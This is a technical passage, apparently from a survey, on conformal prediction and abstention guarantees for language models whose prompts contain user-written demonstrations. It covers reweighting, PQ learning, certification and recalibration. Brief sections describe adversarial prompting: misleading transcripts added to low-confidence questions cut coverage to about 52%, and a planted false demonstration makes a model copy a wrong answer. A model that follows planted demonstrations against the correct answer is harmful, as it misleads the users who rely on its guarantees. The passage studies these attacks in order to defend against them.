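Embeddings can also discard a difference that affects coverage. Suppose prompts with correct demonstrations and prompts with swapped labels have the same embeddings. Each kind makes up half of the calibration set, and coverage is 98% with correct demonstrations and 82% with swapped labels, or 90% overall. If every deployment prompt has swapped labels, the embeddings have the same distribution as in the calibration set, so all the weights are 1 and coverage falls to 82%.

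Pournaderi calls this kind of loss "leakage" and proves that, in the worst case, no rule that sets a threshold from the compressed inputs can avoid it, even with unlimited calibration data. But compression helps if it discards only irrelevant differences. In the simulation where 38% of thresholds were infinite, reducing the input to one well-chosen number cut that share to 8%. Average coverage was then 92.3%, against a target of 90%.

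The model can still read the full prompt. Pournaderi proves a version of the guarantee in which the scores use the complete input and only the weights use the summary. The loss then depends on how much the score distribution varies among inputs with the same summary. For demonstrations, a useful summary might include their number, the balance of their labels and how often those labels agree with the model's zero-shot answers. An embedding trained to capture general meaning might miss all three of these features.

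### Answering only where the data overlap

Another option is to abstain on inputs that the calibration data don't represent. *KMM-CP* (Laghuvarapu, Deb and Sun, 2026) uses kernel mean matching, which chooses weights without a classifier. The weights bring a broad family of averages over the calibration inputs close to the same averages over the deployment inputs. The method caps each weight, at 30 in the experiments, to keep a few cases from dominating. The paper's bound on the coverage error has one term for the mismatch that remains after weighting and another that shrinks as the effective sample size grows.

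The selective version also chooses which deployment inputs to keep, subject to a minimum share, and then recomputes the weights for those inputs. The guarantee applies only to the inputs it keeps. The operator needs a batch of unlabeled deployment inputs, a representation that captures the relevant differences, and enough overlap between the calibration data and the kept inputs.

Laghuvarapu and colleagues tested the method on predicting properties of molecules, not on language models. The test molecules were the 15% farthest from the center of each dataset. The table shows the gap between actual and target coverage, in percentage points, averaged over targets from 50% to 90%.

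| Dataset | No weights | Classifier weights | Kernel mean matching | Selective version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AMES | 16.6 | 10.2 | 7.8 | 6.5 |
| Tox21 | 40.9 | 7.3 | 5.3 | 1.5 |
| BBB-Martins | 42.4 | 39.6 | 31.9 | 21.3 |
| hERG | 3.4 | 2.0 | 2.8 | 0.9 |
| HIV | 18.5 | 29.7 | 8.7 | 1.3 |

Coverage on the HIV dataset was worse with classifier weights than with no weights. The selective version had the smallest coverage gap on every dataset, but it kept only half of the test molecules, chosen for their overlap with the calibration data. Part of its advantage comes from excluding difficult cases. Its average gap on BBB-Martins was still 21 points, so selection didn't always leave a group with reliable coverage.

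### What weighting can do for user demonstrations

If the input is the question alone, as Hu and Su define it, every true weight is 1 and reweighting corrects nothing. The method of Lin and colleagues would have the same problem if the operator embedded only the questions. Estimation noise might make the estimated weights slightly unequal, but these weights would contain no information about the demonstrations.

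Treating the whole prompt as the input shows the shift that demonstrations cause, but zero-shot calibration prompts do not overlap with prompts that contain demonstrations. With the weights of Tibshirani and colleagues, a classifier that recognizes demonstrations would give the new prompt an enormous weight relative to the calibration prompts. The threshold would then be infinite, and the system would abstain whenever a user supplied demonstrations, which is safe but not useful.

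The same failure can go unnoticed with the default λ of Lin and colleagues, which is the largest weight. Suppose the classifier labels all 99 calibration prompts as zero-shot and gives each a weight of 0.001. Then λ is also 0.001, every mass is 1/100, and the threshold is again the 90th smallest score, as if the operator had used no weights. The common factor cancels, although Lin and colleagues write that uniformly low weights make their procedure more conservative. An operator should therefore check how well the classifier separates the two sets of prompts before relying on the threshold.

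Selective kernel mean matching could also give false reassurance here. It must keep a minimum share of the deployment prompts, even if none resembles the calibration data, and its weighted threshold doesn't include a mass at infinity. The mismatch term would remain large, so the operator would have to monitor it and be willing to reject the whole batch.

Including prompts with demonstrations in the calibration set solves the overlap problem only if users' habits don't depend on the system's responses. *Conformal Validity Guarantees Exist for Any Data Distribution* (2024) notes that standard covariate shift requires a deployment distribution that is fixed in advance and independent of the calibration draw. A user who gets no answer may add demonstrations and try again until the system responds. The prompts then depend on the threshold, which is set using the calibration data. Weighted methods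 exist for some shifts of this kind, but the operator would need to know how users react.

Deliberate attacks make this worse. Hu and Su considered an attacker who doesn't know the right answers but can send ordinary questions and observe the system's confidence. The attacker adds a misleading transcript only to the 10% of questions on which the system is least confident. Coverage on those questions fell from 92.2% to 51.9%, while overall coverage fell only from 90.1% to 86.0%. Weights estimated from earlier prompts would not account for an attack like this.

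For ordinary users with stable habits, though, weighting can work well. Suppose an operator samples 2,000 real prompts in March, including any demonstrations users supplied, and has experts label the right answers. Demonstrations appear in 10% of these prompts, but in 30% of prompts by September. The weights are 3 for prompts with demonstrations and about 0.78 for the rest, which reduces the effective sample size to about 1,385. If the prompts within each group are otherwise similar in both months, the weighted threshold restores 90% coverage without new labels.

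The operator would still need unlabeled September prompts to estimate the new share. Lin and colleagues suggest refreshing the classifier periodically as prompts arrive, but note that this would need new theory because the weights would change over time. Refreshing the classifier would also miss a change in what users count as the right answer.

The restored guarantee is still marginal, so people who use demonstrations could have lower coverage than other users. But the March sample contains about 200 labeled prompts with demonstrations, which is enough to set a separate threshold for that group.

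## What no method can guarantee for arbitrary demonstrations

Even a separate threshold for prompts with demonstrations may not help the next user, whose demonstrations may be unlike any used for calibration. No abstention rule can guarantee that user a low error rate while letting the model answer most of their questions, unless the operator assumes something about how the new prompts relate to those in the calibration set.

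### Two worlds with the same calibration data

Let c be a context that appears in no calibration prompt. In two possible worlds, A and B, the operator has the same calibration data, users ask the same questions with c in the prompt, and the model gives the same answers with the same confidence. Every answer the model gives under c is right in World A and wrong in World B.

An abstention rule can depend only on what the operator observes. The operator observes the same thing in both worlds, so the rule answers the same share of questions under c in each. In World B all of those answers are wrong, so the joint error under c equals the share answered. A rule that keeps joint error at or below 10% in every possible world can therefore answer at most 10% of the questions under c. The same limit applies in World A, where the model would have answered every declined question correctly.

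Neither a larger calibration set nor a better confidence score raises the cap. A more accurate model may make World B less likely, but a guarantee without assumptions must hold in World B too.

Selective error is even harder to control. If the rule answers any question in World B, its selective error is 100%, so a limit on selective error under c forces it to abstain on every question, except with whatever failure probability the guarantee allows. Prediction sets face a similar limit. Any of four options could be correct, so each must appear in the set at least 90% of the time, and the average set must contain at least 3.6 options.

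The cap loosens if the operator can rule out worlds as bad as World B. Suppose the operator somehow knows that the model is wrong on at most 40% of questions under c, but not which ones. The system can then answer a random 25% of the questions, which keeps the joint error to at most 25% × 40% = 10%. The choice has to be random because the model's confidence under c may be highest on the questions it gets wrong.

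### What the argument assumes

The argument needs five assumptions, and a repair can work by replacing any of them.

1. **The guarantee applies to prompts with c on their own.** An average over all traffic is easier to guarantee. If at most 5% of prompts contain c, answering all of them adds at most 5 percentage points to the overall joint error. The operator can stay within 10% by limiting the contribution of all other prompts to 5 points.
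2. **The operator never learns a right answer for a prompt with c.** A few labeled prompts of this kind, or corrections from users, would help to tell the worlds apart.
3. **The right answers to calibration questions reveal nothing about right answers under c.** This can be true when demonstrations redefine the task. It is false for a user who asks similar questions and wants the ordinary answers, because the operator can rerun the calibration questions with c in the prompt and count the errors.
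4. **Demonstrations can change the model's answers without limit.** If the system capped their effect, errors under c could not differ much from the zero-shot errors, which the operator has measured.
5. **Any pattern of right and wrong answers is possible.** An operator could assume instead that correctness follows some fairly simple rule, the same for old and new prompts.

A threshold computed from stored zero-shot scores doesn't use reruns, so the 10% cap applies to it even when users want the ordinary answers. Two models could have identical zero-shot scores and equal confidence under c even if one is always right under c and the other is always wrong.

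### PQ learning

Some research in learning theory still allows arbitrary new inputs but drops the assumption that any pattern of right answers is possible. In *Beyond Perturbations*, Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues (2020) call this setting PQ learning, after its two distributions. The learner receives labeled examples from a distribution P and unlabeled examples from a distribution Q that may be completely different. A single unknown rule f determines the right label, 0 or 1, for inputs from both.

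The rule f must belong to a known class C of limited complexity. The usual measure of complexity is the VC dimension d, the largest number of inputs that the rules in C can label in every possible way. For example, the rules that label points on a line as positive inside some interval and negative outside it have a VC dimension of 2.

The learner outputs a classifier h and a set S of inputs on which it will answer. Success depends on two quantities:

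- the error on Q, which is the probability that an input from Q lies in S and h labels it wrongly
- the rejection rate on P, which is the probability that an input from P lies outside S

The error on Q is a joint error, the probability that the learner both answers and is wrong. The learner can't guarantee a low rejection rate on Q, because it may have to reject everything if Q doesn't overlap with P. But the rejection rate on Q exceeds the rate on P by at most the total variation distance between P and Q.

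The interval class shows how a restriction on f can replace labels from Q. Suppose the labeled examples are positive at 3 and 7 and negative at 1 and 9. Every interval that fits them includes the points from 3 to 7 and excludes everything below 1 and above 9, so the learner can safely answer in those regions, even for a test input of 1,000. Between 1 and 3, and between 7 and 9, some intervals that fit the examples disagree. If f could be any function, the examples would determine the label only at the four labeled points.

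### The Rejectron algorithm

Goldwasser and colleagues give an algorithm, Rejectron, that finds the doubtful regions by searching for rules that contradict the classifier:

1. Fit a classifier h from C to the labeled examples. Because f belongs to C, some rule fits them perfectly, so h makes no training errors.
2. Search C for a rule that agrees with h on every labeled example and disagrees with it on as many accepted test examples as possible. At first, all test examples are accepted.
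3. If the rule disagrees with h on more than a share ε of the test examples, reject every input on which the two differ, and return to step 2.
4. Otherwise stop, and answer with h on everything that remains.

Suppose there are 1,000 test examples and ε is 5%. The first search finds a rule that disagrees with h on 200 of them, and the algorithm rejects those. The second finds a rule that disagrees with h on 90 more, which the algorithm also rejects. The third finds at most 30 disagreements, fewer than the permitted 50, so the algorithm stops and answers the remaining 710.

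The true rule f is a candidate in every search because it belongs to C and agrees with h on the labeled examples. If h were wrong on more than 30 of the 710, the last search would have found f or a candidate that disagrees with h even more. The algorithm therefore bounds its errors without knowing any test labels. Each round removes more than 5% of the test examples, so there are fewer than 20 rounds. Because so few rules define the rejected region, and it contains no labeled examples, it is unlikely to contain many new inputs from P.

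With n labeled and n unlabeled examples, the general bound uses

ε = √(8d ln(2n)/n) + 8 ln(16/δ)/n.

With probability at least 1 − δ, the error on future inputs from Q is at most 2ε and the rejection rate on P is at most ε. For a class with d = 10 and δ = 5%, a 10% error bound requires about 440,000 examples of each kind. A separate bound for the test batch has smaller constants and requires about 32,000. Split conformal prediction needs only about 1,000 calibration questions, but it assumes that deployment questions resemble them.

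A better algorithm could not reduce these numbers by much. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that for some classes, the sum of error and rejection can't shrink faster than √(d/n), whereas ordinary learning without a shift achieves roughly d/n.

### Why the learner needs unlabeled test examples

The bound for the test batch holds even against an adversary who knows h and the algorithm and can replace any of the test examples. A rule that judges each input alone can't guarantee this, because the adversary can find one input that the rule accepts and h gets wrong, then submit it thousands of times. Detecting the repetition requires looking at the whole batch.

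Goldwasser and colleagues tested this with handwritten letters. They trained classifiers on eight lowercase letters, then built a test set in which half the images were ordinary and half were near-copies of one misclassified image per letter, each with a single pixel changed slightly. SelectiveNet, an abstention method that does not use the test batch, accepted the repeated mistakes. A simplified version of their approach trains a second classifier to distinguish training images from test images and rejects the images that clearly belong to the test set. At a suitable threshold, it had low error on the test set and rejected few ordinary letters.

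SelectiveNet's error was below 1% when the other half consisted of capital letters. Unfamiliar inputs can therefore be easy to detect one at a time, but a concentration of familiar-looking errors is not easy to detect.

### Faster and more tolerant versions

Kalai and Kanade (2021), in *Towards optimally abstaining from prediction with OOD test examples*, avoid the slow √(d/n) rate by changing the objective. Each abstention has a fixed cost, such as a tenth of the cost of an error. Their method chooses the abstentions that minimize the worst total cost over all rules in C that fit the labeled data. It can compute this worst case without knowing P, Q or f. The expected cost per test example is at most

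(cost of abstaining) × (total variation distance between P and Q) + 2d log₂(3n)/n.

With no shift between P and Q, 32,000 examples and d = 10 give a bound of about 1%, compared with 10% for Rejectron. If P and Q don't overlap, the first term equals the loss from abstaining on everything.

These methods rely on a subroutine that finds the best-fitting rule in C for any labeled dataset, which is computationally intractable even for some simple classes. In *Tolerant Algorithms for Learning with Arbitrary Covariate Shift*, Goel, Shetty and colleagues (2024) avoid this subroutine by assuming that the training inputs follow a standard distribution, such as a Gaussian. For a fixed error level, their algorithms learn decision trees and halfspaces (rules that divide the inputs with a flat boundary) in time that grows polynomially with the number of input features. They also improve a coarser kind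 of abstention, in which the learner accepts or rejects a whole test set, by tolerating moderate shifts where earlier algorithms could reject the set because of a tiny one.

In *Equivalence of Coarse and Fine-Grained Models for Learning with Distribution Shift*, Klivans, Patel and colleagues (2026) prove that without assumptions about the training distribution, an efficient algorithm for rejecting whole test sets yields one for judging individual inputs, and vice versa. Both problems are therefore hard even for halfspaces. Klivans and colleagues avoid this hardness for halfspaces by letting the learner request labels for inputs of its choice before it sees the test set. The corresponding step for an operator would be to write new prompts and pay experts to label them.

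Chandrasekaran, Gkrinias and colleagues (2026), in *Iterative Chow Filtering for Learning with Distribution Shift*, extend efficient PQ learning to more complex rules and allow the labels to drift. They compare the learner with the single rule in C that has the lowest combined error on training and test data. The joint error on Q is then at most

test error of that rule + (training error of that rule + lowest training error in C) / η,

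plus a small term, where η is the permitted rejection rate on P. If the best common rule is wrong on 2% of test inputs and 1% of training inputs, no rule does better in training, and η is 10%, the bound is 2% + 2%/0.1 = 22%. Even slight disagreement between the data and the best common rule can thus make the guarantee too weak for a 10% target.

Goel, Pei and Wang (2026), in *Learning When to Stop*, also study a version of this problem for sequences of actions, such as a robot's movements. They train a policy on recordings of an expert's actions in one environment and give it only the states that the expert visits in another. The policy stops as soon as one of a small set of alternative policies, all consistent with the recordings, would act differently. The amount of data needed doesn't grow with the length of the sequence unless the total penalty for mistakes or the complexity of the policy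 class does. But if the expert visits entirely different states in the two environments, even unlimited recordings from the first can't determine the right actions in the second, so the policy has to stop.

### Treating prompts as inputs to PQ learning

To apply PQ learning to user demonstrations, an operator can train a small classifier to predict whether the language model's answer is right:

| PQ learning | Question answering with demonstrations |
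|---|---|
| Input | The whole prompt, including demonstrations |
| Labeled examples from P | Calibration prompts, each marked by whether the model answered correctly |
| Unlabeled examples from Q | A batch of users' prompts |
| Rule f | The rule that determines which prompts the model answers correctly |
| Classifier h | The small classifier's prediction of "right" or "wrong" |

The system answers a prompt if the prompt lies in S and h predicts "right". Every wrong answer is then an error of h inside S, so the bound on the error on Q also bounds the system's joint error.

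After zero-shot calibration, which prompts Rejectron rejects depends on the rules in the class C. Suppose one of them agrees with h on every zero-shot prompt and contradicts it on every prompt with demonstrations. This rule fits all the labeled data, so Rejectron can reject every prompt with demonstrations in its first round. The two rules describe opposite worlds, like World A and World B, and Rejectron abstains because the labeled data can't exclude either one. The simplified version that distinguishes training inputs from test inputs would also reject all these prompts, much as weighted conformal prediction returns an infinite threshold for them.

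If the operator removed such rules from C, the system would answer more often, but the guarantee would assume that demonstrations don't change correctness in that way. The experiments with swapped labels show that they can. The evidence also suggests that no simple rule captures the changes. When Zhang and colleagues added irrelevant text to prompts, the questions on which a model gained or lost accuracy were hard to predict and differed between models. A class rich enough to describe these changes would have a high VC dimension, and the data required grows in proportion to it.

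A single fixed rule may not exist, because users who send identical demonstrations can want different answers. A model that samples its answers can also be right on one run and wrong on the next. Goldwasser and colleagues show that such exceptions limit what any learner can guarantee. If the operator knows only that some rule in C is wrong on at most a fraction η of both training and test inputs, no learner can guarantee that the error on Q and the rejection rate on P are both below √(η/8). When η is 8%, this limit is 10%.

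The need for a batch also causes practical problems. Someone who has just opened a chat can't wait for thousands of similar prompts to arrive. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest running the method daily and flagging doubtful decisions afterwards, which would suit document processing better than conversation. An operator who wants a separate guarantee for each of nine groups of users can pool the groups' prompts with some from P, but the error target for the pool is then ten times stricter, which requires about 100 times as much data. Goldwasser and colleagues also warn that abstention is no substitute for representative training data, and that a system can harm a group by abstaining on it more often than on others. Here, that group would be the people who supply demonstrations.

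### Promising a minimum answer rate

A system can meet its error guarantee by refusing to answer anyone who supplies demonstrations, so an operator may also want to guarantee a minimum answer rate. In *Certify or Refuse*, Liu, Qiao and colleagues (2026) study certificates that, on deployment traffic, the selective error is at most α and the answer rate is at least β. A certification procedure takes labeled calibration data and unlabeled deployment data, and returns either a threshold with a certificate or a refusal to certify. It is valid if it issues a false certificate with probability at most δ.

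They first bound how much of the traffic can be unlike anything in the calibration data. If the model could be right or wrong on all of these prompts, certification is impossible, except with probability δ, once their share exceeds

1 − (1 − α)β.

For a 10% selective error and a 60% answer rate, the limit is 46% unfamiliar prompts. The other 54% are familiar, so to reach 60% the system also has to answer 6% of all prompts from the unfamiliar ones. If the familiar answers are all right and the unfamiliar ones all wrong, the selective error is 6/60 = 10%. Any errors on familiar prompts lower the limit. An operator can therefore meet both targets by refusing users who supply demonstrations if they are few, but not if they are most of its users.

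When every kind of prompt does occur in calibration, the two promises require different data. Checking the error takes labels, but checking the answer rate only takes a count of how often the model's confidence exceeds the threshold. Let s be the gap between β and the highest answer rate at which the selective error can stay within α. Also suppose that the questions in this gap have an error rate of at least α + κ. Up to constants and logarithms, Liu and colleagues show that certification requires

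β/(κs)² labeled examples and β/s² unlabeled examples.

For β = 60%, a highest possible rate of 70% and κ = 0.2, these come to 1,500 and 60. If the highest possible rate is 65% instead, they rise to 6,000 and 240. A procedure that knows the exact likelihood ratios (the weights) can succeed with roughly these amounts.

### When the weights are unknown

Without the weights, even unlimited data may not be enough. Liu and colleagues prove this for a target of 50% selective error and a 50% answer rate, with weights all between 0.5 and 1.5. The result holds even though the shift is mild and the calibration data include every kind of prompt that occurs in deployment.

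The proof divides much of the traffic into many small pairs of prompt types. Suppose that in each pair, the model is wrong on 75% of one type and 25% of the other, and both types are equally common in calibration. In deployment, one type becomes three times as common as the other. If the harder type becomes more common, the error rate for the pair is 0.75 × 75% + 0.25 × 25% = 62.5%. If the easier type does, the error rate is 37.5%.

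Labeled calibration data show which type in a pair is harder, and unlabeled deployment data show which has become more common. The operator needs both kinds of data from the same pair to tell whether the harder or the easier type has become more common. For any given amount of data, there could be so many pairs that the two datasets almost never share one. The two cases then look nearly the same, but the highest possible answer rate is 75% in one and about 44% in the other. Any valid procedure must therefore refuse to certify at least half the time in some situation where certifying would be correct.

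Prompts with demonstrations can easily fall into this many types, because users can combine examples in very many ways. An operator who adds such prompts to the calibration set may therefore still be unable to certify both promises after the mix changes.

Liu and colleagues restore the guarantee by adding an assumption. Before seeing the data, the operator divides prompts into groups and assumes that all prompts in a group have the same weight. In a synthetic test with about a million samples, their procedure produced a certificate in every run with 4 groups, in 72% of runs with 8, and never with 16 or more. With about four million samples, it did so in every run with up to 32 groups and never with 64. Three yes-or-no features of the demonstrations are enough to define 8 groups, and six define 64.

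Estimating the weights made certification harder. In one setting, the version with known weights certified in every run with 16,384 samples, while the version with estimated weights needed 1,048,576, although the two also differed in other details. In an audit of 1,024 synthetic settings, neither version issued a false certificate, but the version with known weights certified in 583 settings and the version with estimated weights in only 8. If weights vary within a group, false certificates become possible, and the procedure can't detect this from its data.

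### Refusals on real questions

Liu and colleagues also calibrated on SQuAD, a set of questions about Wikipedia passages, and tried to certify performance on NewsQA, which asks about news articles. This test changed the source of the questions but kept the demonstrations the same. They required a selective error of at most 10% and an answer rate of at least 60%, with 95% confidence. The procedure certified neither Llama-3-8B nor DeepSeek-V4-Flash in any of the 1,000 runs for each model.

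A naive procedure that treated the estimated error and answer rate as the true values certified Llama in 99.9% of runs, although 27.8% of the answers were wrong. Its only certificate for DeepSeek was also false.

Liu and colleagues then used the NewsQA labels to estimate the highest answer rate possible at a 10% selective error. It was 5% for Llama and 21% for DeepSeek, far below the promised 60%. Even with a 20% error target, DeepSeek could have answered only about 53% of the questions. More data would therefore probably not have produced a valid certificate. The operator would have needed a better model, a better way to rank its answers, or a weaker promise.

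## Recalibrating for the demonstrations the user sent

The two-worlds argument allows the right answers under a new context to be unrelated to the operator's calibration data. This is too pessimistic for many users, since someone who puts eight worked examples above a chemistry question usually still wants the ordinary right answer. An operator willing to assume this can put the same eight examples above the calibration questions, rerun the model and count its errors.

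### Rerunning the calibration questions

Let d be the demonstrations in a user's prompt. The repair has three steps:

1. Put d above each of the n calibration questions, exactly as it appears above the user's question, and run the model.
2. Record the new score of each right answer, s(xᵢ, d, yᵢ).
3. Sort these scores and take the one in position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, as the threshold τ(d) for this user.

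With 99 calibration questions and a zero-shot threshold of 0.82, the system keeps options with a probability of at least 0.18. The threshold is the 90th smallest score, and if the user's demonstrations confuse the model, rerunning the calibration questions with them might raise it to 0.93. The system would then keep options with a probability of at least 0.07. If the demonstrations help, the threshold falls and the sets shrink. For abstention, the operator counts wrong answers in the rerun and picks the lowest confidence threshold at which the system gives at most 9 of them.

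The proof is the one for demonstrations that the operator fixes before calibration. It doesn't matter that d arrived later, because we can treat d as fixed once the user has sent it. If the user's question is then exchangeable with the 99 calibration questions, one rule scores all 100 cases and the new score is equally likely to have any rank. Therefore

P(right answer in the set | d) ≥ 1 − α.

This guarantee holds for the specific context d, whereas calibrating on a sample of real prompts guarantees coverage only on average over contexts. The guarantee for d is still an average over questions and possible calibration sets. Since every user's threshold comes from the same calibration questions, an unlucky set could lower coverage for many users at once.

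### How a user can break the proof

Recalibration preserves the guarantee only if the user chooses d without regard to the test question. Suppose a user asks for the capital of Australia and includes a demonstration that gives "Sydney" as the seat of Australia's government. The demonstration hardly affects the calibration questions, so the threshold stays near 0.82. On the test question, however, the model copies the demonstration and gives Sydney a probability of 0.95 and Canberra 0.03, so the set contains only Sydney. A user who wrote such a demonstration for every question could push coverage close to zero, even if the operator recalibrated each time. If a known retrieval rule picks the demonstrations, the operator can avoid the problem by applying the rule to each calibration question instead of reusing d.

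The choice of d must not depend on the calibration results either. A user might try 50 sets of demonstrations and keep the one that gives the smallest prediction sets, but its threshold will tend to be too strict by chance. With 99 calibration questions, and if the 50 thresholds varied independently, the strictest would typically have coverage of about 83%. Real thresholds would vary together because they come from the same questions, so the loss of coverage would be smaller. If the operator knows the 50 sets of demonstrations in advance, dividing the error level by 50 preserves the guarantee however the user chooses among them, even if the user chooses again for each question. But that means calibrating at a 0.2% error level, where most prediction sets would contain nearly every option.

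The user's questions also have to resemble the calibration questions. Suppose that, with d in the prompt, coverage is 95% on general questions and 70% on tax law, and tax law makes up a fifth of the calibration set. Overall coverage is then 0.8 × 95% + 0.2 × 70% = 90%, but a user who asks only about tax law gets 70%. Such mismatches will be common, because people tend to write demonstrations about the subject they are going to ask about. Reweighting the calibration questions by likelihood ratios can correct for this, because after the rerun every calibration score already includes the effect of d and only the mix of questions differs.

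Finally, the user's demonstrations must not change which answers are right. Suppose the support team's rule, which calls a message "urgent" only if it mentions a refund, disagrees with the operator's labels on 30% of the calibration messages. A model that follows the rule and gives the team's label a probability of 0.97 each time leaves only 0.03 for the operator's label on those messages. The 90th smallest score is then 0.97, so every set contains both labels and the system abstains, even though the model's answers would have been right for this team. A model that ignores the demonstrations and agrees with the operator's labels passes calibration with a very strict threshold, but it is wrong by the team's definition on 30% of messages.

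### The cost in model runs

Each new context requires one run per calibration question, or 1,000 runs for a set of the size Angelopoulos and Bates recommend. If a company sends 5,000 questions with the same demonstrations, recalibrating adds 20% to the number of runs. Someone who asks a single question would need 1,001 runs. In a conversation, the operator would have to recalibrate at every turn because the context keeps growing.

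Prompt caching greatly reduces the computation needed for the runs. A model that reads from left to right processes the demonstrations before the question, so their internal representations are the same for every question. The operator can compute these once and store them. If the eight demonstrations take up 1,200 tokens and each question 100, rerunning 1,000 questions requires processing 1.3 million tokens without a cache and 1,200 + 1,000 × 100 = 101,200 with one, about 13 times fewer. The saving in computing time is somewhat smaller, because the model still has to attend to the stored tokens for each question.

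Caching helps less when the confidence score requires generated text. The agreement score of Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues uses 11 answers per question, so recalibrating on 1,000 questions would mean generating and comparing 11,000 answers. Using 99 questions would reduce that to 1,089 answers, but true coverage would vary by about 3 percentage points from one calibration set to another.

### Using the user's own examples for calibration

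The demonstrations are themselves questions with answers, and their advantage over the operator's calibration set is that their labels follow the user's definition. Full conformal prediction uses all of them both as context and for calibration. For each candidate answer y, it adds the new question, labeled y, to the n examples, scores all n + 1 cases by the same procedure, and rejects y if the new question's score ranks among the highest. The classical version retrains a model for each candidate, but with in-context learning only the prompt has to change.

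Eight examples, like eight calibration questions, are too few for a 10% error level. Even a rule that rejects a candidate only when it scores higher than all eight examples rejects the right answer with probability 1/9, or 11.1%. At any lower error level, every set contains every option. A 10% level needs at least 9 examples, a 5% level 19 and a 1% level 99.

Even if there are enough examples, the user must have drawn them in the same way as the new question. Users tend to pick clear, typical cases that the model handles well. A threshold set on these cases is too strict for the user's harder questions.

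Mislabeled examples also invalidate the result, and their effect depends on the pattern of mistakes. With 19 examples and a 10% level, the threshold is the second-highest score, so two isolated labeling mistakes can raise it to nearly 1, and the sets then include every option. If the user has mistakenly swapped two labels throughout and the model follows the swap, all the scores are low, and the sets are small and contain the wrong label. At best, the guarantee is then that the set contains the label this user would have given, which is what the support team wants but doesn't help someone who swapped the labels by mistake.

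The proof also requires the model to treat all examples symmetrically, which ordinary language models don't do. They can also copy a label from the prompt, so a candidate inserted as its own example may look right even when it is wrong.

*CAOS* (Waldron, 2026) avoids both problems by giving the model only one example at a time. For a candidate answer, the method computes a score under each example separately and adds up the k lowest scores (k = 3 in the experiments). To calibrate, it scores each example's label in the same way, with each of the other examples in turn as the demonstration. With 19 examples, this takes 19 × 18 = 342 one-example prompts, plus 19 for each new question.

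These scores aren't exchangeable, because the new question is scored against 19 examples and each calibration example against only 18. Waldron still proves coverage of at least 1 − α by comparing the method with a full conformal version, in which the new case also serves as a demonstration for the others. Adding a demonstration never raises the sum of the k lowest scores, so without the new case, the calibration scores and the threshold are at least as high as in the full version. Since the new question's score is the same in both versions, the method's set contains every answer in the full conformal set and is at least as likely to include the right one.

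Waldron tested this on finding landmarks in photographs of faces and on text classification, and the prediction sets were substantially smaller than those from split conformal prediction. The theorem still assumes that the examples and the new case are exchangeable, and it doesn't remove the 1-in-9 limit. The guarantee also applies to a system that reads one example at a time, which may be less accurate than one that reads them all together.

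### Experiments with in-context examples

Deng, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing In-Context Learning for Efficient Full Conformal Prediction*, trained small six-layer transformers whose attention pattern makes the order of the examples irrelevant. In one task, the model had to identify which of four symbols a radio receiver had picked up, given 19 examples from the same receiver. Coverage was close to the 90% target, and the prediction sets averaged 1.216 symbols. On two-class image classification tasks, the sets averaged 1.091 labels.

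The split method did worse because it had to divide the 19 examples into 10 for the context and 9 for calibration, the minimum at this error level. Part of the full method's success came from training the transformer to produce small sets. Full conformal prediction with an ordinary in-context model, which Huang and colleagues studied in *From predictions to confidence intervals*, gave sets about 7.5% larger on the radio task and 6% larger on the image tasks. Running time was about 3 milliseconds per radio signal, compared with about 60 for a method that retrains a network for each candidate.

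In a related method, described in *Predictive Inference Is Really Free with In-Context Learning*, Mukherjee, Antonov and colleagues prompt a transformer repeatedly, leaving out one example each time, and build an interval from the resulting errors. Their guarantee relies not on exchangeable scores but on the stability of transformers trained for in-context learning, meaning that adding or removing one example should change the prediction only slightly. On synthetic data from five classes of functions, their intervals were comparable to or better than those from the standard leave-one-out method. Language models reading user demonstrations can be far less stable. In Liu's experiment, an eighth "cat" label reduced Qwen3-8B's accuracy to zero.

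When labeled examples are scarce, they have to be divided between the prompt and calibration. Park, Park and Chang (2026) studied this division in *Conformal Prediction and Conditional Coverage for Tabular Foundation Models*, using TabPFN and TabICL, transformers that read a table of labeled rows as context and predict a number for a new row. Moving rows from the context to the calibration set made the predictions less accurate but could bring coverage closer to the target. A user with 30 labeled cases might therefore put 11 in the prompt and keep 19 for calibration. The split must be random, because keeping the clearest cases for the prompt would make the calibration cases harder than average.

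*Conditional Conformal Prediction for In-Context Learning* (Lin, 2026) tests the case where labeled data is plentiful. Lin trained transformers on synthetic regression problems and calibrated on 800 cases separate from the demonstrations. Across 44 combinations of model size, task, noise and number of input variables, coverage stayed between 93.1% and 96.1%, against a target of 95%. Extra demonstrations mostly affected the width of the intervals. For the largest model on a task with little noise, going from 1 to 80 examples made the intervals 84% narrower, but for the smallest model they became slightly wider. We would expect recalibration in general to follow this pattern, with good demonstrations making the output more informative and calibration maintaining the coverage.

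A system can also apply conformal prediction before it uses the demonstrations. *Efficient Text Classification with Conformal In-Context Learning* (2025) evaluates a method in which a conventional classifier produces a conformal set of candidate classes, and only those classes go into the language model's prompt. In early results on classifying food hazards, this method could outperform both the classifier and direct prompting with much less computation. User demonstrations can't affect the coverage guarantee for the candidate set if the classifier never reads them, but that guarantee doesn't extend to the language model's final choice from the set.

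None of these experiments tests a general-purpose language model on demonstrations that users wrote. The tasks with numerical results use models trained to predict from examples, and the examples come from the same distribution as the test cases.

### A threshold for each kind of context

If 1,000 runs per user is too many, an operator can sort contexts into kinds, such as prompts with no demonstrations, prompts with balanced labels, and prompts in which every label is the same. The operator then computes a threshold once for each kind, using calibration prompts of that kind. If those prompts are exchangeable with the deployment prompts of the same kind, coverage is at least 1 − α within each kind, however common each one becomes.

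If the demonstrations don't change the right answers, the operator can reuse the same 1,000 labeled questions, running them under contexts drawn from each kind. Eight kinds would take 8,000 runs but only 1,000 labels. The contexts should come from real users, since the guarantee is an average over the contexts within a kind. It can still fail for one user whose demonstrations are unusually harmful.

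A set of demonstrations can belong to several groups. Cherian and colleagues use quantile regression to fit the threshold as a function of group membership, which achieves the target in every listed group at once. An operator could list "more than four examples", "all labels the same" and "labels that disagree with the zero-shot answers" as groups without calibrating each of the eight combinations separately.

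When the operator doesn't know which kind a prompt belongs to, the safest response is to use the largest threshold among all the kinds. Doula and Mühlhäuser prove that this gives coverage of at least 1 − α for every kind on the list, and so for any mixture of them, because raising a threshold can only add answers to a set. But the sets can then be larger than necessary for the other kinds. If the thresholds are 0.82 for zero-shot prompts, 0.93 for balanced labels and 0.99 for identical labels, zero-shot users get sets that include every option with a probability of at least 0.01.

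Doula and Mühlhäuser also propose a two-stage method that rules out some kinds first:

1. Use part of the calibration data to compute a threshold for each kind at a stricter error level, such as 5%.
2. Use the rest to train and calibrate a classifier that guesses the kind from the model's output probabilities. It returns a set of plausible kinds that contains the true one at least 95% of the time.
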